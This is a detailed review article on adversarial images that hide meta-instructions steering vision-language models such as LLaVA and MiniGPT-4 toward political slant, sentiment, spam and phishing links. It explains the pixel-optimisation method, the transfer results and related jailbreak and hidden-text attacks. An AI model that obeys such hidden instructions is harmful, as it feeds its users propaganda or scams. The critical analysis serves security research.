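# Self-interpreting adversarial images: hidden meta-instructions that steer vision-language models

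## What is a self-interpreting image, and who is it meant to deceive?

A self-interpreting image is an ordinary picture whose pixels an attacker has changed slightly so that a vision-language model (VLM) answers questions about it with a slant the attacker chose. A VLM takes an image and text as input and answers in text. The model still describes what the picture shows. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced the attack in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*. They call the hidden change a meta-instruction. The meta-objective is the property it should give every answer, such as a cheerful tone, a political slant or an advertised link.

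The paper's opening example is a chart of a share price that drops steeply towards the end. The researchers showed five versions of it to LLaVA, an open-source VLM, and each time asked how the drop might affect investor confidence. For the clean chart, LLaVA answered that confidence could suffer and that investors might become hesitant. For a chart with a hidden positive meta-instruction, it described the fall as a chance to buy cheaply and diversify. For the negative version, it described instability, fear and selling. The fourth version made it promote Bitconnect, a defunct cryptocurrency scheme, as a company that might be "resilient", and the fifth made it refer the reader to the attacker's web address for more information.

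The positive chart is more informative than the negative one. LLaVA's answer about the clean chart was already negative, so the negative version differs only in degree, and a count of negative answers means little without the same count for the unaltered chart. However, the positive answer is positive partly because it strays from the question, discussing buying opportunities and hardly mentioning confidence.

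### How a picture can act as a prompt

A VLM of this type joins an image encoder to a language model. A text encoder turns the question into a sequence of vectors, called embeddings, and the image encoder turns the picture into further vectors. The model strings the two sequences together and passes them to a language decoder, which writes the answer. Zhang and colleagues write this as

θ(p, x) = θ_dec( θ_T(p) ⊕ θ_I(x) ) = y

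where p is the question, x the image, θ_T and θ_I the two encoders, ⊕ the joining of the sequences and y the answer. The decoder has no separate channel for commands. Whatever reaches it, from the user's sentence or from the picture, arrives as vectors in one sequence, and any of them can influence what it writes.

A perturbation is a small, bounded change to an image's pixel values, computed to alter a model's output. Digital pictures usually store each pixel as three colour values between 0 and 255. Under the L-infinity norm, the perturbation bound, epsilon (ε), is the most that any single value may change. A bound of 32/255 lets each value rise or fall by up to 32 steps, about an eighth of its range. This is large by the field's standards. *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) quotes benchmark results for image classifiers on small photographs that use a bound of 8/255. People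 may still notice a change that stays within the bound.

An attacker can vary an image in far more ways than a text. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) compares the two for MiniGPT-4, another open-source VLM, in which an image of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 32 token positions. There are roughly 10^362,507 such images, but at most 10^128 texts of 32 words from a vocabulary of ten thousand. Pixel values also vary almost continuously, so an attacker can calculate which way to adjust each one. In a text, an attacker can only replace one word with another, and the text version of the attack that Qi and colleagues built for comparison needed about twelve times as much computation.

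The other piece of background is the soft prompt, a short run of trained vectors placed in front of a language model's embedded input. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, froze a language model and trained only these vectors. They steer the model as a written prompt would, but they need not correspond to any words, and optimisation can adjust them freely. In an 11-billion-parameter model, this method matched full retraining on a standard set of language tests while training over 20,000 times fewer parameters.

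An attacker normally can't submit a soft prompt, because a chatbot accepts text and files rather than embeddings, and it converts text by looking up each token in a fixed table. Images avoid this restriction because the image encoder outputs continuous vectors, which sit beside the question in the decoder's input. Qi and colleagues pointed out that optimising an image is technically the same as tuning a prompt. The attacker has less freedom than Lester and colleagues had, since the encoder must produce the vectors from a picture close to the original, but anyone can post the resulting file.

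### The threat model

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) coined the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks through third-party content that a user gives to a model or that the model fetches for the user. Their main cases involved text instructions on a web page, invisible to the reader, that a search assistant read and followed. The user is the victim of such an attack.

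An attacker makes a self-interpreting image by adding a perturbation to a legitimate picture, then puts it on a web page, in a social media post or in a personal message. The victim comes across the image and asks a VLM about it. The attacker does not know what the victim will ask, cannot add to the question, and may not know which model the victim uses. The attacker does need full access to some VLM to compute the perturbation, and whether the image also works on other models has to be tested.

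Zhang and colleagues have propaganda, spam and phishing in mind. They cite evidence that propagandists already use generative AI to rewrite legitimate news with a political slant. With a doctored image the propagandist would no longer have to publish the slanted text, because the victim's own assistant would write it, in reply to the victim's own question. That only works if the reply looks normal, and two conditions capture the requirement. Write z for the meta-objective and δ for the perturbation, so that the model's answer is y = θ(p, x + δ). The attack succeeds when

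α(y, z) = 1 and β(p, x, y) = 1, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Alpha (α) is a yes-or-no test of whether the answer satisfies the meta-objective. Beta (β) tests whether the answer fits the question and the image. The same answer must pass both tests, even when the attacker never saw the question. The last clause keeps the altered picture within epsilon of the original.

An answer can satisfy beta without being true. In another of the paper's examples, LLaVA is given a photograph of men standing in a row with rifles and asked who they are. For the clean picture, it describes a group of men, probably soldiers. With one perturbation it describes them as a liberation army, and with another as terrorists, "likely members of the Taliban". Both answers address the question and concern the armed men in the photograph, but the clean answer supports neither label and includes the caveat that the image alone could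 not settle what the men were fighting for. A propagandist would want answers like these, which fit the picture but are unfounded. They also make beta hard to score, because a judge has to decide how far an interpretation may stray before it stops being about the picture.

### Attacks that meet only one condition

Jailbreak images are the best-known related attack. Qi and colleagues optimised a picture to make a model more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences, and the model then complied with a wide range of harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. In this attack, the user is the attacker and submits the image with the request, so it doesn't matter to them whether the reply suits the picture. Zhang and colleagues tried a jailbreak image on a question about a diagram from their own paper, and LLaVA replied that the paper's main focus was the opinion that humans are a plague on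 the earth. Such a reply may satisfy alpha if toxicity is the goal, but it plainly fails beta, and an innocent user would see at once that something was wrong.

Classical adversarial examples make a model misperceive the picture, so that it reports something that is not there. Bailey and colleagues distinguish such attacks, which change the data in an image, from their own, which hides instructions in it.

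Their image hijacks come closest to self-interpreting images. In the simplest version, an optimised image makes LLaVA output the same sentence whatever the user asks, inviting them to download a guide from malware.com. With a perturbation bound of 32/255, this worked on all 1,000 held-out instructions. Zhang and colleagues contrast their own images with this fixed-string version. The contrast is fair for this version, because users will soon notice something is wrong if a model replies "Yes, this is an excellent paper!" to a request for a definition.

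Bailey and colleagues also trained images to do more than produce fixed strings. Their Prompt Matching method trains an image so that the model's output probabilities resemble those it would give if a written prompt preceded the question. They used a prompt asserting that the Eiffel Tower now stands in Rome, and when LLaVA was shown the resulting image and asked about the river beside the tower, it answered the Tiber. The answer was on topic, and the optimisation had not used that question. The attack worked less often than the fixed string, succeeding on 40% of 20 test questions with a bound of 32/255 and 85% with no bound. The test questions all depended on the tower's location, while the starting picture showed a French village, so the experiment does not show whether the model could still discuss the picture. Zhang and colleagues therefore add less than their comparison suggests, since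 others had already used an image to steer varied answers, and the new element is the requirement that those answers stay faithful to the picture.

### Text hidden in the image

An attacker might also skip the optimisation and write the instruction into the picture, in tiny letters or in a shade close to the background. Zhang and colleagues tried this on MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, the three open-source VLMs they attacked, but it failed because those models could not reliably read even black text on a white background. This was a good reason to use perturbations in 2024, but it is a much weaker one now.

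In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Cisco researchers Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) measured how well newer models read and obey text in images. They rendered 1,000 harmful prompts as black text on white images of 1024 by 1024 pixels, at twelve font sizes, and counted how often each model complied. The models began to read the text reliably at a font size of around 8 to 10 pixels. Between 6 and 10 pixels, compliance rose from 15% to 73.5% for Mistral-Large-3, from 1.2% to 21.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 0.3% to only 6.4% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o obeyed 35.6% of the same prompts as plain text, so its low compliance with images is due more to refusal than to failure to read the text.

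A second Cisco paper, *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (Balakrishnan and Mendapara, 2026), combined text with perturbations. The researchers started with images of text that blur, rotation or small size had made hard to read. They then computed a perturbation of at most 32/255 that brought each image closer to the meaning of its text, as measured by four publicly available embedding models. They needed no access to the models under attack. Compliance rose from 0% to 28% for Claude on heavily blurred text and from 0% to 16% for GPT-4o on text rotated by 90 degrees. These are the best results from five kinds of degradation, on 50 samples. Both started at 0% because the researchers chose prompts that worked as plain text on both models and failed as degraded images. Mistral's compliance fell in three of the five settings.

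Cisco's *Reading Between the Pixels* blog series concludes that such images could carry instructions past text-scanning filters and still be readable to the target model. This is plausible, but Balakrishnan and Mendapara did not test any detector. The experiments also did not simulate an unsuspecting victim. In the font-size study, the accompanying message told the model to follow the instructions in the image, and the prompts were harmful requests of the kind that safety training teaches models to refuse. A model might be less likely to refuse a mild instruction to be upbeat about a company, or it might ignore the instruction when the user has asked about something else. Neither Cisco paper tested either possibility. Still, the obstacle that ruled out hidden text in 2024 no longer exists for models like these, and writing words into a picture takes much less skill and computing power than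 optimising a meta-instruction.

### Where the idea came from

Two of the five authors, Eugene Bagdasarian (spelled Bagdasaryan in earlier papers) and Vitaly Shmatikov, had worked on slanted but plausible output before they turned to images. In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) described "model spinning", in which an attacker retrains a language model so that, for example, it summarises any article mentioning a particular name in a positive light and treats other articles normally. The spun model has a main task, an accurate summary, and a meta-task, the slant. Beta recognisably derives from the main task and alpha from the meta-task. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also noted that the two tasks can coexist because a text has many acceptable summaries, and the attacker only needs the model to favour some of them. When there is only one right answer, as in sorting items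 into categories, a model can't spin its output without making an error. The same should hold for pictures, where a request to count the people leaves much less room for spin than a request to explain what they are doing.

Model spinning requires control over a model's training, or over a model that the victim later builds on. In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) instead put the attack in the input and targeted the user. They first tried to find an image with the same embedding as a written instruction, but this failed because the image and text encoders come from different models and do not produce matching vectors. So they optimised the image to force a particular first reply, stating that the model would always follow some instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. This reply stayed in the conversation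 history, and the model followed the instruction in later turns.

The trick's inventors acknowledged a flaw in it, which was that the victim could read the instruction in the model's first reply. They also set no bound on the perturbation and gave a few demonstrations rather than a systematic test. Meta-instructions avoid the flaw because they slant each answer directly, without the model first stating the instruction. *Soft Prompts Go Hard*, the paper on meta-instructions, appeared as a preprint in July 2024, and its authors renamed it for the USENIX Security Symposium in Seattle in August 2025.

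## How is the instruction put into the pixels, and how strongly does it steer the answers?

Zhang and colleagues put a meta-instruction into an image without encoding it as a sentence. They first have a more capable language model write answers with the slant they want, then search for a perturbation that makes the target VLM likely to give those answers.

### From written answers to pixels

The researchers gave GPT-4 a picture and its label and asked it to write 100 questions that real users might ask about the picture. They then had GPT-4 answer each question under the chosen instruction, for example "with a positive spin". For spam and links, the instruction was to end an ordinary answer with a fixed sentence about Bitconnect or a web address.

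An automatic evaluator then checks the answers. It returns c = 1 for an answer that follows the instruction and c = 0 for one that does not, and the whole set has to satisfy

φ = (1/N) Σ c(y_i, t\*) ≥ 0.8

where N is the number of questions, y_i the answer to question i and t\* the instruction. If fewer than 80% of the answers pass, GPT-4 writes them again. The failed answers in an accepted set stay in it, so a VLM that imitated GPT-4 perfectly might still score only about 80%. The researchers trained on 40% of the pairs and kept 60% for testing.

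Training changes only the pixels, and the model's own weights stay fixed, as in soft-prompt tuning. The search solves

min_δ L( θ_dec( θ_T(p_i) ⊕ θ_I(x + δ) ), y_i^(z) ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where p_i is a training question, y_i^(z) is GPT-4's answer to it with slant z, x is the original picture and δ the perturbation. L is the cross-entropy loss. It adds up −log P over the tokens of the target answer, where P is the probability that the model gives to each token after the picture, the question and the tokens before it. A token with a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the loss, and one with a probability of 50% adds only 0.7. In words, the attacker looks for a change to the picture, no larger than epsilon, that makes the slanted answers as probable as possible.

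The search method is projected gradient descent. At each step, the program calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would reduce the loss on a few of the training pairs, and moves the value slightly in that direction. If a value is then more than epsilon from the original, the program resets it to the limit. Zhang and colleagues ran 2,000 steps with an epsilon of 32/255, which took between one and three and a half hours per image on one or two graphics cards.

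The formula has no term for relevance, so the beta condition enters only through the training answers. A single perturbation has to lower the loss on 40 different answers, and an image that pushed the model towards one fixed sentence would do badly on nearly all of them. The 40 answers share a slant but otherwise depend on the question and the picture, so the loss falls furthest if the perturbation adds the slant and leaves the model able to use the question and the picture. If the target is the same string for every question, as in the simplest hijack of Bailey and colleagues, the model can ignore the question without raising the loss.

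This method also differs from Bailey and colleagues' Prompt Matching in using GPT-4. Prompt Matching aims only to reproduce the effect of a written prompt on the target model, but an image trained on GPT-4's answers can in principle steer the model better than a written instruction would.

### The 2025 results

For the 2025 paper, the researchers took ten pictures from MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and five from ImageNet, which is organised by object. They attacked MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP with twelve meta-objectives. They used small classifiers to score the answers for sentiment, formality and language, ChatGPT to judge political bias and spam, and a text search to check for the link.

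Each altered picture was compared with two baselines. In the first, the model received only the clean picture and the question. In the second, it also received an explicit text instruction, which a real attacker could not add.

In the positive-sentiment test on MiniGPT-4, each picture had 60 questions. The share of positive answers was 18% with the clean picture, 44% with the altered picture, and 61% with the text instruction. The perturbation therefore raised the share about three fifths as much as the text instruction did.

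The table gives the percentage of test answers that met each meta-objective, in the order clean picture / text instruction / altered picture.

| Meta-objective | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 18 / 61 / 44 | 13 / 68 / 41 | 11 / 36 / 43 |
| Negative | 16 / 16 / 33 | 3 / 25 / 5 | 26 / 2 / 18 |
| Neutral | 66 / 78 / 70 | 84 / 82 / 85 | 63 / 69 / 83 |
| English | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 99 / 100 |
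| Spanish | 0 / 79 / 80 | 0 / 1 / 21 | 0 / 1 / 37 |
| French | 0 / 77 / 79 | 0 / 8 / 31 | 0 / 5 / 36 |
| Formal | 99 / 100 / 97 | 98 / 98 / 99 | 94 / 13 / 98 |
| Informal | 1 / 60 / 18 | 2 / 2 / 36 | 7 / 99 / 21 |
| Republican bias | 0 / 22 / 45 | 0 / 27 / 18 | 0 / 13 / 27 |
| Democratic bias | 0 / 15 / 38 | 0 / 37 / 15 | 0 / 10 / 37 |
| Spam | 0 / 36 / 51 | 0 / 9 / 33 | 0 / 1 / 49 |
| Link | 0 / 11 / 22 | 0 / 9 / 25 | 0 / 1 / 31 |

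The altered picture comes within ten percentage points of the text instruction in only 11 of the table's 36 cases, which doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' claim that all twelve meta-instructions achieve results "comparable to explicit text instructions". In seven of those 11 cases, the clean picture already scored 66% or more. English and formal style score near 100% even with the clean picture, so they can hardly be used to test the attack.

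In the other cases, the altered picture usually works better than the text instruction. Its success rate is more than ten percentage points higher in 19 cases, including Spanish on LLaVA (21% against 1%) and spam on InstructBLIP (49% against 1%), and more than ten points lower in six, such as informal style on MiniGPT-4 (18% against 60%). The altered pictures are least effective at producing negative sentiment. Compared with clean pictures, they raise the share of negative answers only from 3% to 5% on LLaVA and lower it on InstructBLIP.

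Some of the images outperformed text instructions that worked poorly. InstructBLIP wrote formally 94% of the time with no instruction, but only 13% of the time when the text told it to be formal. When the text told it to be informal, 99% of its answers were informal. The added sentence seems to have disrupted the model's replies regardless of which style it requested. With the formal image, 98% of answers were formal, only four percentage points more than with no instruction.

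The clean picture is a better baseline. Compared with it, the altered picture raised the rate by more than ten points in 26 of the 36 cases, so the effect is real and fairly general. But it is far from reliable. If we leave out neutral, English and formal answers, which the models mostly give anyway, more than half of the answers had the slant in only three cases. These were Spanish, French and, barely, spam, all on MiniGPT-4. The paper's introduction claims that the user's whole conversation with the model will follow the meta-instruction, a much stronger claim than these results support.

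Part of the shortfall may come from questions whose answers can't easily be slanted. In one of the paper's examples, LLaVA answers that an apple is red whether the picture is clean or has a Democratic or Republican meta-instruction. The answers differ only when the user asks what the colour represents. For the clean picture it is ripeness, for the Democratic one "the redistribution of wealth", and for the Republican one the blood of Americans who died for freedom. Zhang and colleagues did not score factual and open questions separately, so the size of this effect is unknown.

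### Do the images recover suppressed abilities?

LLaVA's developers built it on Llama 2, which they trained further on questions and answers about images. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that this training suppressed some of the language model's ability to follow instructions, and that their images restore it by acting as soft prompts. This would explain why an image can make LLaVA write Spanish when a plain request can't. It also fits the result for MiniGPT-4, which follows the plain request 79% of the time, a rate the image barely improves.

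There is good evidence for the first half of the conjecture. Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on a standard LLaVA dataset. They then gave it text classification tasks with strict rules about which label to print, including nonsense labels and swapped ones. The trained model followed these rules less well than the original chat model. In one example, it wrote a sentence saying that a film review was positive, although the instruction allowed only the single word. Adding 5,000 examples with explicit format instructions, about 3% of the training data, substantially reduced this decline in rule-following. The tests covered only label printing, which is a narrow part of following instructions.

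In *Why do LLaVA Vision-Language Models Reply to Images in English?*, Hinck, Holtermann and colleagues (2024) studied a closer parallel to the failure to write Spanish. They asked four LLaVA-style models questions in fourteen languages, once with a picture and once with a written description in its place. With the picture, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA answered in the question's language 11 to 19 percentage points less often, depending on the benchmark.

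They could reverse part of this without retraining. They took one sentence in both English and the target language, calculated the difference between the two versions' outputs at an intermediate layer, and added it to that layer's output while the model wrote. In the 13-billion-parameter model, this removed 42% of the loss. The model evidently could still answer in other languages, and changing its internal vectors could bring out that ability, much as the conjecture requires. But the same trained models did better with a description than with a picture, so the presence of an image is part of the problem and instruction tuning can't be the whole explanation.

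The second half of the conjecture is harder to establish, because a soft prompt that works is weak evidence of a hidden ability. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, tuned soft prompts for small networks that predict coin flips. The prompts produced good predictions even from networks with random, untrained weights, which had no hidden ability to bring out. But predicting coin flips is very different from writing Spanish sentences, and these prompts did not have to pass through an image encoder. Genewein and colleagues also cite experiments by Petrov and others in which such prompts brought out skills a model already had but could not add new ones. A perturbation is unlikely to have given LLaVA the ability to write Spanish, but it may well have supplied the tendency to end an answer with a sentence about Bitconnect.

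The comparison also favours the picture. The optimisation used 40 worked answers about that picture, while the text instruction was a single untuned sentence. A prompt that included some of the worked answers would be a fairer comparison, and if it did as well as the picture, the answers would explain most of the picture's advantage.

Other experiments could test the conjecture more directly. One could give the original Llama 2 model written captions and the same instructions. If the conjecture is right, the model should follow the instructions that LLaVA fails to follow. Another could attack a VLM whose training included format instructions like those of Shiono and colleagues, where the image's advantage over text should be smaller. A third could train an image towards something that the underlying language model cannot do at all. If that worked, the images would do more than recover old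 abilities. Zhang and colleagues ran none of these experiments, and the conjecture remains plausible but untested.

### The 2024 figures were higher

The September 2024 version of the paper, *Soft Prompts Go Hard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), reported much stronger results for some objectives. The altered pictures made LLaVA include the spam in 91% of its answers and the link in 67%, compared with 33% and 25% in the 2025 version. For positive sentiment on MiniGPT-4, the picture outperformed the text instruction in 2024, by 62% to 53%, but did worse than it in 2025, by 44% to 61%.

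In the 2024 version, the researchers used five ImageNet pictures and 60 questions for each, 40 for training and 20 for testing. In the 2025 version, they used fifteen pictures from two collections and 100 questions for each, 40 for training and 60 for testing. This raised the number of test answers per objective from 100 to 900.

LLaVA's answers about the clean pictures also differed, with 39% positive in 2024 and 13% in 2025. The choice of pictures and questions could have caused that, or a change in how the researchers ran or scored the models. The published figures aren't enough to determine why the success rates fell. The 2025 figures deserve more weight because they cover three times as many pictures and nine times as many answers.

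### Do the answers still fit the picture?

All these success rates measure the alpha condition, whether an answer has the slant. To test beta, the researchers asked ChatGPT whether each answer was relevant to the picture's label and answered the question. About 96% of answers passed, compared with none for a jailbreak image with the same perturbation bound. The jailbreak result shows that a small perturbation alone does not keep answers on topic, which supports the argument that relevant training answers do.

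The 96% is less impressive than it looks because it includes answers in which the attack failed, and ordinary answers are naturally relevant. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many answers met both conditions, but the two rates imply a rough minimum. For sentiment on MiniGPT-4, about 4% of the answers were irrelevant. Even if all of these were positive, 40% of the answers to the positive images would still have been both positive and relevant, so most of the positive answers were also relevant.

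The check is also easy to pass. A reply that links a red apple to the blood of fallen Americans is about the apple and answers the question, but many users would find it very odd.

The researchers also compared the pictures themselves, using the target model's image encoder. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 for identical directions. On MiniGPT-4, an altered picture had an average similarity of 0.580 to its original, compared with 0.535 for two unrelated pictures and 0.685 for a picture and an ordinary edited copy. The altered picture's score is therefore closer to the score for unrelated pictures than to the score for edited copies. The same holds for InstructBLIP (0.269, compared with 0.181 for unrelated pictures and 0.427 for edited copies), but not for LLaVA (0.335, compared with 0.230 and 0.414).

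Zhang and colleagues accept that the perturbations lose some of the picture's content. The loss might be larger than it appears from these numbers, since the figure for edited copies on MiniGPT-4 is 0.860 in a later test in the paper. However, the perturbation works by changing the embedding, so some drop is inevitable, and the measure is a poor guide to what the model can still describe. On LLaVA, the jailbreak image scores 0.311, almost as high as the self-interpreting images, yet none of the model's answers about it were relevant. It is more informative to ask the model directly whether the label describes the picture. MiniGPT-4 answered yes 67% of the time for altered pictures, against 69% for clean ones. The rate fell from 100% to 96% for LLaVA and from 93% to 83% for InstructBLIP.

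The paper measures pixel-level similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure at matching positions and gives 1 for identical pictures. The altered pictures averaged 0.35 to 0.37, close to the 0.38 to 0.39 of the edited copies, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the perturbations maintain image quality. This comparison is lenient because the edits included mirror flips and changes of perspective, which leave a picture recognisable but move almost every pixel, lowering the average. A picture with visible speckling could easily match that average.

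### Smaller perturbations

Making the change less visible also makes it much less effective. When the bound was halved to 16/255, the positive rate on MiniGPT-4 fell from 44% to 26%. The paper gives the positive rate for clean images as 18% in its main results but 8% in this comparison. The 18% figure must be correct, because every answer is positive, negative or neutral, and the three clean rates add up to 100% only with that figure. Halving the bound therefore cut the gain over clean images from 26 percentage points to 8. The 2024 version reported a smaller loss, from 39 points to 28.

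The researchers also tried limiting the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, which lets some pixels change a lot if others change little. They cite Sharif and colleagues, who found that a perturbation with an L2 norm of 6 is less noticeable to people than one with an L-infinity bound of 16/255.

| Perturbation limit (MiniGPT-4, 2025) | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
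| Clean picture | 18% | 16% | 66% |
| L2, 6 | 25% | 20% | 76% |
| L2, 12 | 40% | 20% | 78% |
| L2, 24 | 83% | 35% | 72% |
| L-infinity, 16/255 | 26% | 27% | 54% |
| L-infinity, 32/255 | 44% | 33% | 70% |

At an L2 norm of 6, the picture adds only 7 points to the positive rate and 4 to the negative. Zhang and colleagues call this a good balance between stealth and effect, but a user would see little effect in any one answer. At a norm of 24, the positive rate reaches 83%, well above the 61% from the text instruction. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the picture measures 224 by 224, a norm of 24 means a typical change of about 16 steps out of 255 per value. An L-infinity bound of the same 16 steps gave a positive rate of only 26%, so being able to change some values more than others seems to help a great deal.

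Zhang and colleagues print example pictures for each size of change but did not ask people whether they noticed anything wrong with them, so the results don't show how visible the changes are in practice. They also did not test whether readers find the slanted answers plausible or persuasive, and they leave that question to future research.

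## Does the image still work on another model, another picture or in a longer conversation?

An attacker who posts an altered picture usually doesn't know which model will process it. An image transfers if it was optimised on one model but also works on another. Zhang and colleagues measured transfer by optimising images on the 13-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4, then showing them to four other open-source VLMs and to GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI. They tested only the three sentiment objectives.

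The table gives the percentage of answers with the intended sentiment, first for the clean picture and then for the altered one. The last column is the sum of the three altered rates.

| Target (language model) | Positive | Negative | Neutral | Sum of altered rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna 7B) | 15 / 32 | 12 / 43 | 73 / 86 | 161 |
| MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2 7B) | 26 / 44 | 5 / 35 | 69 / 86 | 165 |
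| InstructBLIP (Vicuna 13B) | 11 / 31 | 26 / 42 | 63 / 88 | 161 |
| LLaVA (Llama 2 13B) | 13 / 47 | 3 / 12 | 84 / 59 | 118 |
| GPT-4o | 28 / 23 | 5 / 6 | 67 / 83 | 112 |

On the four open models, the altered pictures averaged 39% positive, 33% negative and 80% neutral, compared with 16%, 12% and 72% for clean pictures. Zhang and colleagues call these transfer results robust. On GPT-4o, which is not included in the average, the positive rate fell, the negative rate rose by one point, and only the neutral rate rose much. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may process images in an unknown way first, or that its image encoder may be too different.

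### The best of ten versions

These figures are probably too high because the researchers took ten versions of each perturbation from different points in the optimisation and kept the one with the highest success rate. They had no such choice of versions for the clean picture.

Suppose a perturbation does nothing and 15% of a model's answers are positive anyway. With 60 questions per picture, as in the main experiment, the measured rate typically varies by almost five percentage points by chance. The best of ten independent measurements would average about 22%. The ten versions share the same questions, so the real bias from picking the best one is probably smaller, but it always favours the attack.

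Some transferred images worked better than images made for the target model, the opposite of what one would expect. Images from MiniGPT-4 made 47% of LLaVA's answers positive, compared with 41% for images optimised on LLaVA. Transferred images made 42% of InstructBLIP's answers negative, compared with 18% for images optimised on InstructBLIP. The choice among ten versions may explain part of this.

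The paper does not say which model's answers were used to choose the best of the ten versions. If they were the target's, an attacker who doesn't know the target could not do the same, although they could test ten versions on a few popular chatbots before posting one. This makes the GPT-4o result even weaker, because even the best of the ten versions produced a lower positive rate than the clean picture.

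### Did the slant transfer, or only a disturbance?

The sums in the table give a rough check on whether the perturbations pass on the chosen slant or only change the model's answers in some other way. Every answer is positive, negative or neutral, so if the three kinds of image affected a model in the same way, the three rates would add up to about 100%. A larger sum means that each image pushed the answers towards its own objective, although picking the best of ten could add roughly 20 points by chance.

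The two MiniGPT-4 versions and InstructBLIP, with sums between 161 and 165, are far above that, unlike LLaVA and GPT-4o, so the slant transferred to the first three models. LLaVA's answers clearly changed, but with the neutral images 41% of them were positive or negative, compared with 16% for clean pictures. The perturbations may simply make LLaVA's answers more emotional, whatever the instruction. Checking this would require the number of positive answers that the neutral and negative images produced, which the paper does not report.

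The three models with good evidence of transfer are also similar to the source model. Two are smaller versions of MiniGPT-4, and the third, InstructBLIP, uses the same language model as the source, Vicuna 13B.

### Why images often fail on other models

Earlier work gave reason to expect little transfer between models. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open models, optimising jailbreak images on single VLMs and on groups of eight. Like Zhang and colleagues, they searched for pixels that made a set of chosen answers more probable. Every image worked on the models used to make it, but almost none worked on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or language model.

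An image optimised on one model worked partially on another only when the two were near-copies. In one experiment, four VLMs had the same components and starting weights, and their training data overlapped. An image optimised on the first raised the score for harmful and helpful answers on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first model. Further training of a single model also weakened the effect. An image made after one pass through the training data scored about 40% after three passes, compared with about 30% without an attack. Using eight near-copies of the target together worked almost perfectly in most cases, but few attackers have that many near-copies of a commercial model.

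Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation based on a simple pair of networks. The first computes

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ turns the input x into a list of H numbers, called its representation, and w weights those numbers to give the output. The second network uses a transformed representation, Q⁻¹φ(x), and transformed weights, Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Its output is

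(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = wᵀQQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x)

so the two networks give the same output for every input. Any change to the input therefore affects both equally.

A change δ to the representation, by contrast, moves the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). These are equal for every δ only if wᵀQ = wᵀ, that is, if Q leaves the weights unchanged. For example, suppose the representation has two numbers, w is (1, 0), and Q is a quarter turn. The change δ = (1, 0) raises the first output by 1. In the second network, the quarter turn makes it (0, 1), whose dot product with w is 0, so the output does not change.

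A particular δ can still have the same effect on both networks by chance, but this is unlikely when there are many dimensions. If Q is a random rotation, the best attack on the first network keeps on average about √(2/(πH)) of its strength on the second, or roughly 1% for H = 5,000 dimensions. The attack is also as likely to push the second network's output the wrong way as the right way.

Soft prompts are changes of this kind, because they enter the language model as vectors. Gupta and colleagues optimised soft prompts of 80 vectors to jailbreak one language model and tried them on others with vectors of the same length. The prompts rarely worked on the other models, but they did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama 3 model that differed only in fine-tuning. The average cosine similarity between the representations of these versions was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently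 developed models.

The researchers argue that images act like soft prompts in VLMs that connect an image encoder to a language model through a projector, which converts the encoder's output into vectors for the language model. They compared several such VLMs and found that no two had similar image vectors after the projector. The same pixels become differently arranged vectors in each model, so an instruction that depends on one model's arrangement can fail in another.

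This predicts that meta-instructions should transfer to close relatives of the source model and fail elsewhere. The results of Zhang and colleagues roughly fit that prediction, but nobody has measured how similar the models in their test are, so the match is an inference. Two results are harder to explain. First, Schaeffer and colleagues found that a shared language model was not enough for jailbreaks to transfer, yet InstructBLIP took on the slant. Perhaps a change of tone needs a smaller push than a jailbreak, which has to overcome safety training. Second, random rotations would push the answers the wrong way half the time, but 11 of the 12 rates on open models rose, although the choice among ten versions helped. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that the two-network argument is a simplification, because real networks differ by more than a rotation.

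### Commercial models in 2026

Some image attacks do transfer well to commercial models, but they have a different aim. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) introduces VISTA, which makes a model describe a different picture from the one the user sees. To find the regions that matter most for the description, VISTA covers parts of the original with grey patches and asks an open model, Qwen3-VL, about the result. It then changes mainly those regions, by at most 16/255, until eight openly available image encoders give the picture an embedding close to that of a target picture.

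The attack succeeded on 93% of 100 picture pairs for GPT-5, 81% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It made the images without querying any of these models. In one example, all three described a panda as a dog. The attack's main advantage over an older one, M-Attack, is on Claude, where M-Attack reached only 9%, compared with 96% on GPT-5.

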